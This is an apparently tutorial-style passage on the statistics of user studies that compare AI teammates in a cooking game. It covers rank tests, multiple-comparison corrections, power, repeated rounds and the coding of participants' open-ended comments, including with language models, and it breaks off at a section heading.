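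The 66 participants completed a tutorial and then played one two-minute round with each partner, in random order and without knowing the methods. At the end they ranked all three. PIP came first for 48 people, GAMMA for 10 and GOAT for 8. PIP's first-choice share is therefore 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 82%. (This interval and the others for shares below use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula in small samples.)

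The paper's statistics are precise enough to recover how many people gave each of the six possible orders:

| Order, best to worst | Participants |
|---|---|
| PIP, GAMMA, GOAT | 27 |
| PIP, GOAT, GAMMA | 21 |
| GAMMA, PIP, GOAT | 8 |
| GAMMA, GOAT, PIP | 2 |
| GOAT, PIP, GAMMA | 2 |
| GOAT, GAMMA, PIP | 6 |

If nobody gave tied ranks, these are the only counts that match the published first choices, test statistic and effect sizes. They also reproduce the published p-values.

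### The Friedman test

The Friedman test checks whether the partners' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Each participant gives 1 to the best partner, 2 to the next and so on, and the researchers add up the ranks for each partner. With n participants, k partners and rank sums R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

Q = 12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₖ²) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

In the burrito study, the rank sums are 92 for PIP, 145 for GAMMA and 159 for GOAT. If participants had no preference, each would be around 132.

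Q = 12 / (66 × 3 × 4) × (92² + 145² + 159²) − 3 × 66 × 4 = 37.85

If participants ranked the partners at random, Q would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three partners, Q would average 2, and the probability of a value of 37.85 or more would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

### Strong evidence of a modest agreement

A p-value this small might suggest that the participants were nearly unanimous. Kendall's W, which measures how far they agreed, gives a different impression. It divides Q by the highest value it could have reached, so that 1 means everyone gave the same order and 0 means the partners' average ranks were identical:

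W = Q / (n × (k − 1)) = 37.85 / (66 × 2) ≈ 0.29

Two randomly chosen participants would agree 62% of the time on which of two partners ranked higher, compared with 50% if they had ranked the partners at random.

The two results are consistent because Q grows with the number of participants even when their level of agreement stays the same. The next table keeps W at 0.29 and changes only the number of participants.

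| Participants | Q | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 11.5 | 0.003 |
| 36 | 20.6 | 0.00003 |
| 66 | 37.8 | 0.000000006 |

With 10 participants, the same level of agreement would not be significant. The p-value mostly reflects how certain it is that *some* shared preference exists, and 66 participants are enough to clearly detect a moderate one.

W can also understate agreement on the main question, whether participants preferred PIP, because it measures agreement on the whole order. Participants were split over the other two partners, with 37 ranking GAMMA above GOAT and 29 ranking GOAT above GAMMA. If all 66 had ranked PIP first and divided evenly over the other two, W would still have been only 0.75. A clear majority preferred PIP to each of the others, with 50 ranking it above GAMMA and 56 ranking it above GOAT.

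### Comparing two partners at a time

The Friedman test doesn't identify which partners differ, so researchers then compare them in pairs, usually with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between each participant's scores for the two partners, drops any zeros, and orders the rest by size, ignoring the sign. The smallest difference gets 1 point, the next 2, and so on, and equal differences each get the average of the points for their positions. The test then compares the total points favouring one partner with the total favouring the other.

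Forty-three participants placed PIP and GAMMA next to each other, and 23 placed them two ranks apart. Each one-rank difference therefore gets 22 points, and each two-rank difference gets 55.

| Difference | Favours PIP | Favours GAMMA | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rank | 29 people | 14 people | 22 |
| Two ranks | 21 people | 2 people | 55 |
| Total points | 1,793 | 418 | |

This gives p = 0.000005. Subtracting 418 from 1,793 and dividing by the total of 2,211 points gives an effect size of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means every difference favours PIP. Against GOAT, the effect size is 0.67.

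The Wilcoxon test suits scores better than rankings. A two-rank gap between PIP and GAMMA only means that the participant put GOAT in between, which doesn't necessarily indicate a stronger preference. A sign test avoids this problem by counting only how many participants ranked each one above the other. If 66 people chose between PIP and GAMMA by tossing a coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 16 would be about 0.00003. Both tests lead to the same conclusion here, but they might not in a study with closer results.

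Testing several pairs raises the risk of a false positive. Four partners form six pairs, and six independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result when no differences exist. Holm's correction keeps this risk at or below 5%. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match.

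Yang and colleagues applied the correction to four tests, comparing PIP with each rival on rankings and on team scores. It made little difference, because even after multiplying by four, a p-value of 0.000005 is only 0.00002. They did not test GAMMA against GOAT. A sign test on the 37 to 29 split gives p = 0.39, so the study doesn't show which one people prefer.

The correction matters more when a paper reports many comparisons with p-values near 0.05. Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with five other methods on seven survey statements, which makes 35 possible tests, and mentioned no correction. One or two of 35 tests would typically be significant even if participants saw no difference between the partners.

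### Models of preference, and majorities that go in a circle

Tests show whether partners differ. Researchers who want a single scale of popularity can fit a model instead. The Bradley-Terry model gives each partner a positive strength s, and the probability that a participant prefers partner A to partner B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the participant picks a favourite from all the partners, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a partner's probability of being picked is proportional to its strength.

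The Plackett-Luce model, fitted to the rankings in the burrito study, gives strengths of about 0.66 for PIP, 0.20 for GAMMA and 0.14 for GOAT. The probability of the order PIP, GAMMA, GOAT is then 0.66 × 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.14), or about 0.39. The model therefore predicts that 25 or 26 people would give this order, and 27 did. It does worse with the eight people who ranked GOAT first. It predicts that about six of them would put PIP second, but six put it last. These eight may have wanted something different from a partner than the majority did, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

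Both models assume that one scale fits everybody. Majorities don't have to behave that way. In the following invented example, 60 participants fall into three equal groups:

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | A | B |

Of 60 participants, 40 prefer A to B, 40 prefer B to C, and 40 prefer C to A. Whichever partner the researchers choose, two thirds of the participants would prefer the same alternative. Each majority is significant in a sign test, even after Holm's correction (p = 0.04). But all three partners have the same average rank, so the Friedman statistic and Kendall's W are both 0. A Bradley-Terry model would give the partners equal strengths and predict an even split for every pair.

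Someone who saw only the Friedman result would conclude that people had no preferences, when they had strong preferences that formed a circle instead of a ranking. A table of how many participants preferred each partner to each of the others would show the circle. Preferences in the burrito study aren't circular, since PIP beats both rivals and GAMMA narrowly beats GOAT.

### CooT's first choices

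CooT's 18 first places out of 36 compare with 8 for MEP and 5 each for HSP and behaviour cloning. Wang and colleagues present these counts without a significance test, but they are easy to check. If all four partners were equally popular, each would have about nine first places. A chi-square test adds up the squared differences from nine, each divided by nine:

(9² + 1² + 4² + 4²) / 9 = 12.67

With three degrees of freedom, p is about 0.005. The first places were almost certainly not an even lottery.

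CooT's popularity is much less clear. The 95% interval for 18 out of 36 is 34.5% to 65.5%, so CooT could be the favourite of anywhere from about a third to about two thirds of potential users.

Its lead over MEP is also uncertain. Of the 26 people who put one of these two first, 18 chose CooT, and a sign test gives p = 0.08. Holm's correction for CooT's three comparisons works out as follows:

| CooT against | First choices | p | Multiply by | Corrected p |
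|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 18 to 5 | 0.011 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Behaviour cloning | 18 to 5 | 0.011 | 2 | 0.03 |
| MEP | 18 to 8 | 0.076 | 1 | 0.08 |

In the second row, doubling 0.011 gives only 0.02, so the correction raises the value to match the row above. CooT's lead over HSP and behaviour cloning remains statistically significant after the correction, but its lead over MEP could be due to chance.

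This comparison leaves out the ten people who put HSP or behaviour cloning first, although they also ranked CooT and MEP. If eight of them had ranked CooT above MEP, the overall split would be 26 to 10 and clearly significant (p = 0.01). If they had divided evenly, it would be 23 to 13 and even less conclusive than before. Wang and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing each participant's full ranking in a 36-row table.

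### Team scores and undefined margins

As with rankings, readers need to know how much scores vary. Yang and colleagues report that teams in the burrito study averaged 476.0 points with PIP (standard error 22.7), 370.4 with GOAT (18.4) and 355.7 with GAMMA (19.7). A standard error is the typical distance between a study's average and the average that an unlimited number of similar participants would produce. PIP's lead over GOAT is 105.6 points. Even ignoring that the same people played with both, the standard error of that difference is √(22.7² + 18.4²), or about 29, so the lead is more than three and a half times its standard error.

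The CooT study reports its scores in the same format:

| Partner | Average team score |
|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.0 ± 3.8 |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 |

Wang and colleagues don't define the figures after the ± in this table. In their simulations, such figures are standard deviations between training runs, but the human study apparently had only one run per method. CooT's 10.5-point lead over MEP could be overwhelming or negligible, depending on what they mean:

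| Meaning of the ± figures | Standard error of CooT's lead over MEP | p |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations between participants | 1.8 | below 0.001 |
| 95% margins of error | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| Standard errors | 10.8 | 0.33 |

The first meaning is the least plausible. Scores for a single round are multiples of 20, so if a partner averages 51 points, its round scores must have a standard deviation of at least 10. If rounds vary independently, averaging eight reduces this to about 3.5. A standard deviation of 3.8 between participants would then leave almost no room for differences in skill. With either of the other meanings, CooT's lead over MEP is not significant in this rough calculation. A paired test might still find it significant, since it would remove differences in general skill.

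The CooT paper describes the lead as a clear margin. That may be correct, but the published figures can't confirm it.

### What ten participants can show

IBTS (Influence-Based Team Steering), the method introduced in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trains an agent to steer its team towards ways of working that earned high scores in training. Ten participants played alone with the three AI partners, IBTS, MEP and GAMMA. Another 20 played in ten teams of two, with one AI partner at a time.

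With so few participants, a Wilcoxon test can't produce a very small p-value, however large the difference. If the partners were equally good, each participant would be as likely to score higher with one as with the other. Ten participants can then produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of pluses and minuses. The two most extreme patterns are all plus and all minus, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is

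2 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00195

In the Pipeline kitchen, single participants averaged 251.4 points with IBTS and 173.7 with GAMMA, and the paper reports a corrected p of 0.0039. This is the lowest p possible with ten participants, doubled by Holm's correction for two comparisons. It means that all ten scored higher with IBTS, but p would be the same whether they scored 5 points higher or 500.

The possible p-values are also far apart. With ten participants and no ties, the only ones near the 0.05 threshold are 0.037, 0.049 and 0.064. The corrected p for IBTS against MEP in the same kitchen (251.4 against 217.0) is 0.039, which isn't one of them. That value is possible with nine participants, so one participant may have scored the same with both partners and been dropped from the test. Alternatively, the correction may have doubled a p-value of 0.0195, which would make it a Bonferroni correction, simpler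 and stricter than Holm's.

With five participants, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can never be significant at the 0.05 level, because its lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six, the lowest is 0.03, but correcting for two comparisons raises it above 0.05. A study with two planned comparisons therefore needs at least seven participants, and with seven, all of them must do better with the same partner for the strongest comparison to pass.

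Whether a difference is significant also depends on how many tests the correction covers. *Beyond Partner Diversity* compares IBTS with two rivals in three kitchens at two team sizes, which makes 12 comparisons. Four are significant. Two are in Pipeline, and two are among the teams of three in Forced Coordination, where IBTS averaged 479.1 points, MEP 435.1 and GAMMA 423.0 (corrected p = 0.035 for both). The paper corrects separately for each kitchen and team size, so each correction covers only two comparisons. If Holm's correction had covered all 12, only IBTS's lead over GAMMA in Pipeline would have remained significant, at p = 0.02.

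Correcting within each kitchen separately is reasonable for a question about one kitchen. It is too lenient for a general claim that IBTS works better with people, because any of the 12 comparisons could be significant by chance. The eight non-significant comparisons also don't show that the partners are equally good. With ten participants, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences across participants.

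### How many participants a preference needs

Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. Suppose that a share p of all potential participants prefers partner A to partner B. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the number of participants is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a 60–40 preference, √(0.6 × 0.4) is 0.49, so the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 people.

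| True preference | Participants for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55–45 | 783 |
| 60–40 | 194 |
| 65–35 | 85 |
| 70–30 | 47 |
| 75–25 | 29 |
| 80–20 | 20 |

Halving a preference's distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. These figures apply to a single comparison. If the researchers compare their partner with three others and plan for the strictest step of Holm's correction, they need about 259 people to detect a 60–40 preference and about 63 to detect a 70–30 preference.

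Most studies in this field have between 20 and 150 participants, so they can detect lopsided preferences but will usually miss a 60–40 one. With 36 participants, as in the CooT study, a sign test would detect a 60–40 preference only 16% of the time. Such a preference can still matter. If a developer were choosing a partner for a million players, picking the one most of them prefer would please 200,000 more players.

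Some researchers care less about significance than about estimating the share of participants who rank a given partner first. Estimating a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 97 people, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 385.

Comparing scores generally takes fewer people than comparing preferences, because scores show the size of each participant's difference as well as its direction. If the average difference between two partners is half a standard deviation and the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 69% of people score higher with the better partner. Detecting this takes about 34 people with a paired t-test on the scores, while a sign test, which only counts who did better, takes about 52.

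### Small studies that succeed exaggerate

Besides hiding real preferences, low power inflates the ones that researchers find. With 36 participants, a sign test reaches p < 0.05 only if at least 25 of them, or 69%, prefer the same partner. If the true preference is 60–40, every significant result in the right direction must overstate it. On average, these results show 72% preferring the better partner, which is a lead of about 45 percentage points when the true lead is 20.

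This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. If twenty research groups each ran this study, about three would get a significant result. If only those three published, readers would see three independent studies that agreed on a strong preference, and all three would be wrong about its size.

With ten participants, a paired t-test on scores is also significant only if the average difference is at least 0.72 standard deviations, so a significant result will overstate a small true advantage. IBTS's lead over MEP in Pipeline may not be inflated much, because it was 16% with people and 17% in the paper's much larger set of simulated games in the same kitchen. CooT's lead over MEP has no such support, because MEP scored slightly higher than CooT in simulated games in Coordination Ring.

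### Counting people instead of rounds

In the CooT study, 36 participants each played eight rounds with each partner, for a total of 288 rounds per partner. Treating these as 288 independent results would repeat the mistake of Carroll and colleagues, who counted games instead of people. A skilled player scores well in most of their eight rounds, so a second round with the same person adds less information than a round with a new person would.

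If ρ is the correlation between two rounds by the same person with the same partner, and m is the number of rounds, the rounds are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

total rounds / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at an illustrative 0.5, the 288 rounds provide as much information as 288 / 4.5 = 64 independent rounds. Treating all 288 as independent would make the standard error less than half its proper size. If two separate groups each played such rounds with a different partner, and the partners were equally good, this mistake would produce a significant difference more than a third of the time instead of 5%. Even with unlimited rounds per person, 36 people could provide no more information than 72 independent rounds at this correlation.

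The simplest remedy is to average each person's rounds with each partner and analyse the averages. Another is to fit a model with a term for each participant, if it also allows people to differ in how well they get on with a particular partner. The same applies to preferences: Strouse and colleagues collected up to 1,140 judgements from 114 people, but their effective sample size for conclusions about people in general is closer to 114.

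*Beyond Partner Diversity* correctly treats each participant as one unit in its Wilcoxon tests when people played alone with the AI partner, and each team as one unit when they played in pairs. The 20 people in the second group therefore count as ten units, because the two members of a team share one score.

### Unpaired tests on paired data

Ignoring who played which round can also make a real difference harder to detect. All 73 participants in the CECP study played with all six partners, so Zhang and colleagues could have compared each person's score with CECP to their score with another partner. Instead, they used Welch's t-test, which assumes that the two sets of scores come from different people. They used a paired Wilcoxon test for the ratings.

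An unpaired test gives up the main advantage of a within-subject design, because differences in skill between participants no longer cancel out. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person's scores with two partners correlate at 0.5. With 73 people, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points in an unpaired test and 2.3 in a paired one, so a 6-point lead gives p = 0.07 unpaired and p = 0.01 paired. The CECP participants were also divided between two kitchens. If one kitchen allows higher scores, this adds more noise that pairing would remove.

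The mistake probably worked against the researchers. CECP's lead in team scores was significant against all five rivals despite the weaker test, and a paired test would most likely have given smaller p-values. The mistake is more dangerous when a result is not significant, because a study that found no difference between two partners may have missed one by using an unpaired test that ignored the pairing in the data.

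### Who the participants are

All these calculations treat participants as a random sample of the people the researchers want to draw conclusions about. In practice, the participants are the people who answered the advertisement. The IBTS participants were between 20 and 35 years old, and 23 of the 30 were men. Men also outnumbered women by three to one in the CooT study, and the COLE study and the study by You and colleagues both relied on students.

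Online panels reach a wider range of people. The CECP participants, recruited through Prolific and paid $11 each, were aged 19 to 72, and 56% were women. But their median age was only 28.5. People who regularly take paid online studies may also be faster with a keyboard than the general public, or more inclined to rush.

The mix of participants can change a first-choice share without much effect on the width of its confidence interval. Suppose 55% of men and 35% of women would rank CooT first. Its share would be 50% in a sample with three men for every woman, and 45% in one with equal numbers. No study described here shows that men and women differ in this way. Experience with video games is a more likely source of differences, since practised players may want a fast partner and beginners may want a patient one. Only seven of the CooT participants had played the commercial Overcooked, too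 few to compare with the other 29.

Privacy rules can make it impossible to check whether rankings came from different people. Yang and colleagues gave each participant a random number and collected no names, IP addresses or device information, so they can't tell from the data whether anyone took part twice. If someone did, the assumption that the 66 rankings came from 66 people would be false.

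## Collecting and coding open-ended comments

A ranking records which partner a participant preferred, but not why. Researchers have to ask for the reasons, and many use an open comment box. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, participants could answer "Other comments or observations?" at the end of each survey. Wang and colleagues published all 144 comments from the CooT study verbatim, so readers can check what the comments support.

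### What comments add

Comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to ask about. Three participants noticed that CooT would not add an onion to a pot that already had some in it, a habit that spreads onions over two pots and delays the first delivery. The developers could not have learned this from the ranking or the ratings.

Comments can also reveal problems with the study. One participant praised CooT for "placing egg", but the game has no eggs. The participant may have just misread the onion picture, but several such comments would suggest that people had not understood the instructions. Similarly, if a participant named a method or explained which partner must be the researchers' own, the blinding may have failed.

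The main weakness of comments is that people only mention what comes to mind. Six participants complained that CooT blocked their way. CooT may never have blocked the other 30, or they may not have thought it worth mentioning. Zhang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by having every participant rate fixed statements about obstruction and adaptation after each round. These make partners easier to compare, but they only cover what the researchers foresaw, which would not have included half-full pots.

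Fixed questions can also influence the comments, as the CooT study's adaptivity rating probably did. Putting the comment box first would help, but only in the first block, because participants know the questions by the second.

### Turning comments into data

To compare partners, researchers sort the comments into categories called codes and count them. The definitions make up a codebook. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, describe a common way to write one. Several people read a sample of comments, suggest codes and agree on their names. They try the codes on a larger set, write formal definitions, and add examples of comments that do and don't fit. A codebook for the CooT comments might include these entries:

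| Code | Definition | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The partner stood where the participant wanted to walk | "often block my way" | "always blocks my strategy" |
| Change during play | The partner behaved differently in later rounds | "not good at first, but imporve after that" | "It responded quickly" |
| Idleness | The partner stood still for no visible reason | "It stops moving sometimes" | "delay a little bit" |

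At least two people should then code every comment independently and discuss their disagreements only afterwards. They should not know which partner a comment is about, so researchers can shuffle the comments on all partners into one list and keep the methods in a separate file.

Researchers usually report how well the coders agreed. The percentage of matching decisions can be misleading, because two coders who rarely use a code will agree on most comments by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

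κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 comments mentions adaptation:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Coder 1: no | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder says yes to 15% of the comments, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.15 × 0.15 (both yes) + 0.85 × 0.85 (both no) = 0.745.

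κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. If the second coder had answered no for every comment, the two coders would still have agreed on 85 comments, but kappa would have been 0.

Kappa is unstable when a code is very rare or very common. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's codes for 60 teacher interviews with those of human experts. On one theme, the model matched the experts 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. Taking a majority vote over ten runs raised agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49. Those percentages correspond to four disagreements out of 60 and two, so a difference of two interviews was enough to move kappa from slight to moderate. Publishing the full two-by-two table,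 as above, lets readers see when a code is rare or common enough to cause this.

### Language models as coders

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the first sorting of the comments. Whether this is a good idea depends on the model and the task.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer et al., 2026) reports some of the best results. The study tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic interviews in which refugees described their needs. The models had to pick the main need from nine categories. Two experienced people had already done the same task and disagreed on only 5.3% of the interviews. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, 32 configurations reached at least 0.80 and the best reached 0.92. Reasoning before answering made a large difference, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.61 to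 0.82.

Camporese and colleagues used material closer to the CooT comments. In 263 short comments, students in an experiment explained whether they thought a piece of software was vulnerable. Four models matched the human coders on 74% to 86% of decisions, but average kappa was only 0.26 to 0.61. The models were especially bad at recognising unclear answers, with kappas from 0 to 0.44. The format may have contributed, because the models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once. GPT-5 sometimes marked one code as present in every comment.

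*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for survey answers. The model gets one answer at a time with no memory of the others, the categories appear in random order, and every query runs twice. Wang and colleagues instead asked Gemini to go through the comments on all four partners and list the relevant ones.

Better prompts also improve agreement. In Tang and colleagues' study, a model that reasoned step by step reached a kappa of 0.36 with a first-draft prompt and 0.60 with a refined one. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, got above 0.6 on three of four themes after tuning their prompts. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), ChatGPT without a tuned prompt reached 0.46, while a smaller model trained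 for the task reached 0.75. Newer models have surpassed most of those tested, so these figures probably understate what a current model can do.

Random errors mostly make differences between partners harder to detect, but systematic errors can create false differences. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) found that models overused the code "Sharing Negative Feedback", in the worst case applying it 5.25 times as often as people did. If that happened equally with all four partners in a cooking study, the complaint counts would be too high, but the partners' ranking might still be correct. The overuse might differ between partners, however, if the model knows which one each comment is about. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement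 with 4,800 short texts. All four agreed less with the same texts when told that the author was a person from China. Those texts were about politics and health, so the result doesn't prove that a model would favour a partner called CooT, but removing the names is an easy precaution.

Errors in a language model's labels are most likely to change the conclusion when differences are small. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For results near the 0.05 significance threshold, the error rate approached 70%.

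People who see a model's labels before choosing their own tend to adopt them, so having a person check the labels helps less than one might expect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. Their majority decisions included 40% of the labels a model had suggested when they worked without the suggestions, and more than 80% when they saw them first. The number of excerpts given one particular label rose from 4 to 19 out of 200. Experts may be harder to sway than these online workers, but a checker who has seen the model's answer is still not an independent second coder.

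Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a model codes badly. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models coded 2,560 messages from teachers. The average overlap between two people's codes was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 between a person and a model. Yet an education expert who didn't know the source of the codes preferred the human and model versions about equally often (51.5% and 48.5%). This is one expert's judgement, but it suggests that some of the disagreement came from reasonable differences in interpretation.

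Two people could code all 144 short comments in an afternoon, so they hardly need a model to save time. They could then use one to look for anything they had missed.

### The counts in the CooT study

Wang and colleagues used one prompt to have Gemini find comments with "explicit mentioning of adaptation" and another to have it find negative comments. In both, they told the model to come up with its own criteria first, which the paper does not list. A researcher then checked the selected comments for false positives and the rest for omissions. The paper reports no kappa.

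| Partner | Comments noting adaptation | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 9 | 13 |
| HSP | 5 | 21 |
| MEP | 4 | 11 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 19 |

The sorting was not blind, because both prompts named the four methods and asked for a rate for each. The paper concludes that the counts agree with the rankings and confirm that participants saw CooT as "a more adaptive and smoother collaborator".

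The complaint counts only partly match the rankings. CooT and MEP, the two partners most often ranked first, together drew 24 complaints, while the other two together drew 40. But MEP drew fewer complaints than CooT, which is hard to reconcile with CooT being the smoothest partner. HSP drew more complaints than behaviour cloning, even though participants rated HSP higher for collaboration and adaptivity.

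The paper lists which participants made each kind of comment, so readers can compare partners person by person. Nine people complained about CooT but not MEP, and seven about MEP but not CooT. A sign test gives p = 0.80, so these complaints don't separate the two partners. Eight people mentioned adaptation for CooT but not behaviour cloning, and two did the reverse (p = 0.11). CooT's leads over MEP and HSP in mentions of adaptation are even less certain (p = 0.23 and 0.34).

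Complaints are also a poor measure of preference, since people criticise partners they like. One participant complained that CooT stood in front of the pot holding a plate, then called it "the best to collaborate".

Some of the comments are coded wrongly. Those coded as negative include "okay", about HSP, and "Nice guy.", about behaviour cloning, which is a complaint only if it was sarcastic. They leave out a comment on CooT that begins "Disappointed" and two that describe MEP as getting worse over time. Correcting these five gives 14 complaints for CooT, 13 for MEP, 18 for behaviour cloning and 20 for HSP. The order stays the same, but the gap between MEP and CooT shrinks, and MEP now has only one fewer complaint.

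The prompt for negative comments also told Gemini to ignore any comment that mentioned improvement. Under this rule, one participant's comment that CooT "would block me at first" but got better does not count as negative. A partner that seems to improve therefore gets more comments noting adaptation and fewer negative ones.

### "Learns very fast"

One participant wrote of a partner, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." The partner was trained by behaviour cloning and couldn't learn during play because it chose its actions based only on the current state of the game.

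The participant may still have seen a real change. Suppose someone starts leaving onions on the middle counter in the fifth round. The partner now picks one up, as it would have done in the first round if an onion had been there. Another participant described something similar, writing that in the last round the behaviour-cloning partner had worked out the middle-counter plan and waited for onions near the pot. The participant had changed how they played, and the partner's fixed habits happened to suit the change. A few lucky rounds at the end can also look like progress.

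People also saw declines that can't have happened. One wrote that behaviour cloning helped at first but later blocked the way and did nothing.

Comments about behaviour cloning can therefore serve as a baseline for mistaken impressions of adaptation. Three of 36 participants (8%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 22%) credited it with adapting, compared with nine of 36 (25%) for CooT. If CooT attracted mistaken impressions at the same rate as behaviour cloning, about three of its nine comments would be mistaken and the other six would reflect something else. MEP and HSP are less suitable as baselines because their memory lets them react to earlier events.

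Even this gap depends on how the comments are coded. The published count for behaviour cloning leaves out one comment that it "can learn how to use the middle area" and another that it "seems to adapt a little bit". Three of the nine CooT comments describe no change, such as "The agent can wait me to put onions." Adding the two behaviour cloning comments and dropping the three CooT comments would leave CooT with six and behaviour cloning with five. This recount isn't blind either, so it should not replace the published figures, but it shows how easily the difference could disappear.

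CooT may well have adapted to people, as it did to simulated partners, but the comments can't establish this because participants wrote much the same things about a partner that could not adapt.

### Jokes, halos and comparisons

One participant's four comments were "hehehe", "hahaha", "wuwuwu" and "yayaya". Such answers are a predictable result of asking for a comment after every block. Coders need a category for them, or they will have to guess what the answers mean. "Wuwuwu" is a way of writing sobs in Chinese, so it could be a complaint about HSP or only another sound in the series.

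One-word answers such as "useless" and "great" are clearer but add little to a ranking. Another participant described the partners as "not bad", "better", "bad" and "Very bad", which is a ranking in words. Many participants were evidently writing in a second language and might have explained more in their first language.

Wang and colleagues analysed the comments partly to show that CooT's results did not come from a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of something raises people's opinion of everything else about it. Comments can't rule this out, because the same person wrote the comment and gave the ratings minutes apart, so a halo would affect both. A comment that describes an event, such as the partner waiting for an onion at the middle counter, is better evidence than one that calls the partner "smart", because researchers can check whether the event happened.

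Comments that compare partners can be ambiguous without the order of play. One participant compared both CooT and MEP with the first partner, which must have been either HSP, which this person called "useless", or behaviour cloning, which was "great". The remark that MEP was much like the first is negative if the first partner was HSP and positive if it was behaviour cloning. The order of play would show which it was, and researchers can give coders that information without revealing the methods by replacing "first" with a neutral code such as "partner Q".

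When participants compare agents, a complaint about one agent can also end up in the comment on another. One participant wrote "Agent 2 often block my way" in a comment on HSP, which was agent 3. A coder or a model searching for complaints about blocking could easily count this one against HSP.

### Checking comments against the game log

The game software logs both players' positions and actions at every step, so researchers can check many comments against the record. One participant complained that the behaviour cloning partner had stood still in the seventh round "for about 15 mins", although a round lasts 40 seconds. Researchers could use the log to check how long the partner stood still and whether both pots were full at the time, as the participant said.

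Complaints about blocking are just as easy to check. Researchers can count the blocked moves in each round, where a player tries to step onto the partner's tile and stays put, and see whether people who complained had more of them. Two participants wrote that CooT blocked them less as time went on. Their comments would be supported if blocked moves fell over the eight rounds with CooT but not with behaviour cloning. If blocked moves fell equally with both, the participants had probably learned to walk around their partners. Researchers can't tell from the count who was at fault, since two players who meet head-on block each other, but they can also see in the log who backed up.

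Recordings can explain preferences that questionnaires leave unexplained. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* needed recorded games to trace MEP's good ratings in Coordination Ring to its fixed route. Recordings are also a fairer basis for exclusions than odd comments, since the person who wrote "hehehe" may have played all 32 rounds with full attention. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, two of the researchers independently reviewed the recorded games and removed participants who had not cooperated or had missing data, which left 68 of 71.

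Researchers can also use the log to test adaptation directly. They can take situations from the eighth round and run CooT on each one twice, once with its record of the earlier rounds and once with an empty record. If the action probabilities hardly differ, CooT was not using the record, even if the participant believed it had adapted. If they do differ, researchers can check whether the change suited that participant, for example by making CooT more likely to collect onions from the middle counter for someone who always left them there.

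## What a preferred partner is preferred for

A participant may rank a partner first because the team scored well, because the partner was easy to play with or seemed friendly, or because the participant felt in control. Researchers usually hope the ranking reflects how well the partner cooperated. The participant's reasons often coincide, since a partner that keeps out of the way is easy to play with and also helps the team deliver more soup. To find out which reasons matter, researchers need cases where different reasons favour different partners.

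### Similar scores, different preferences

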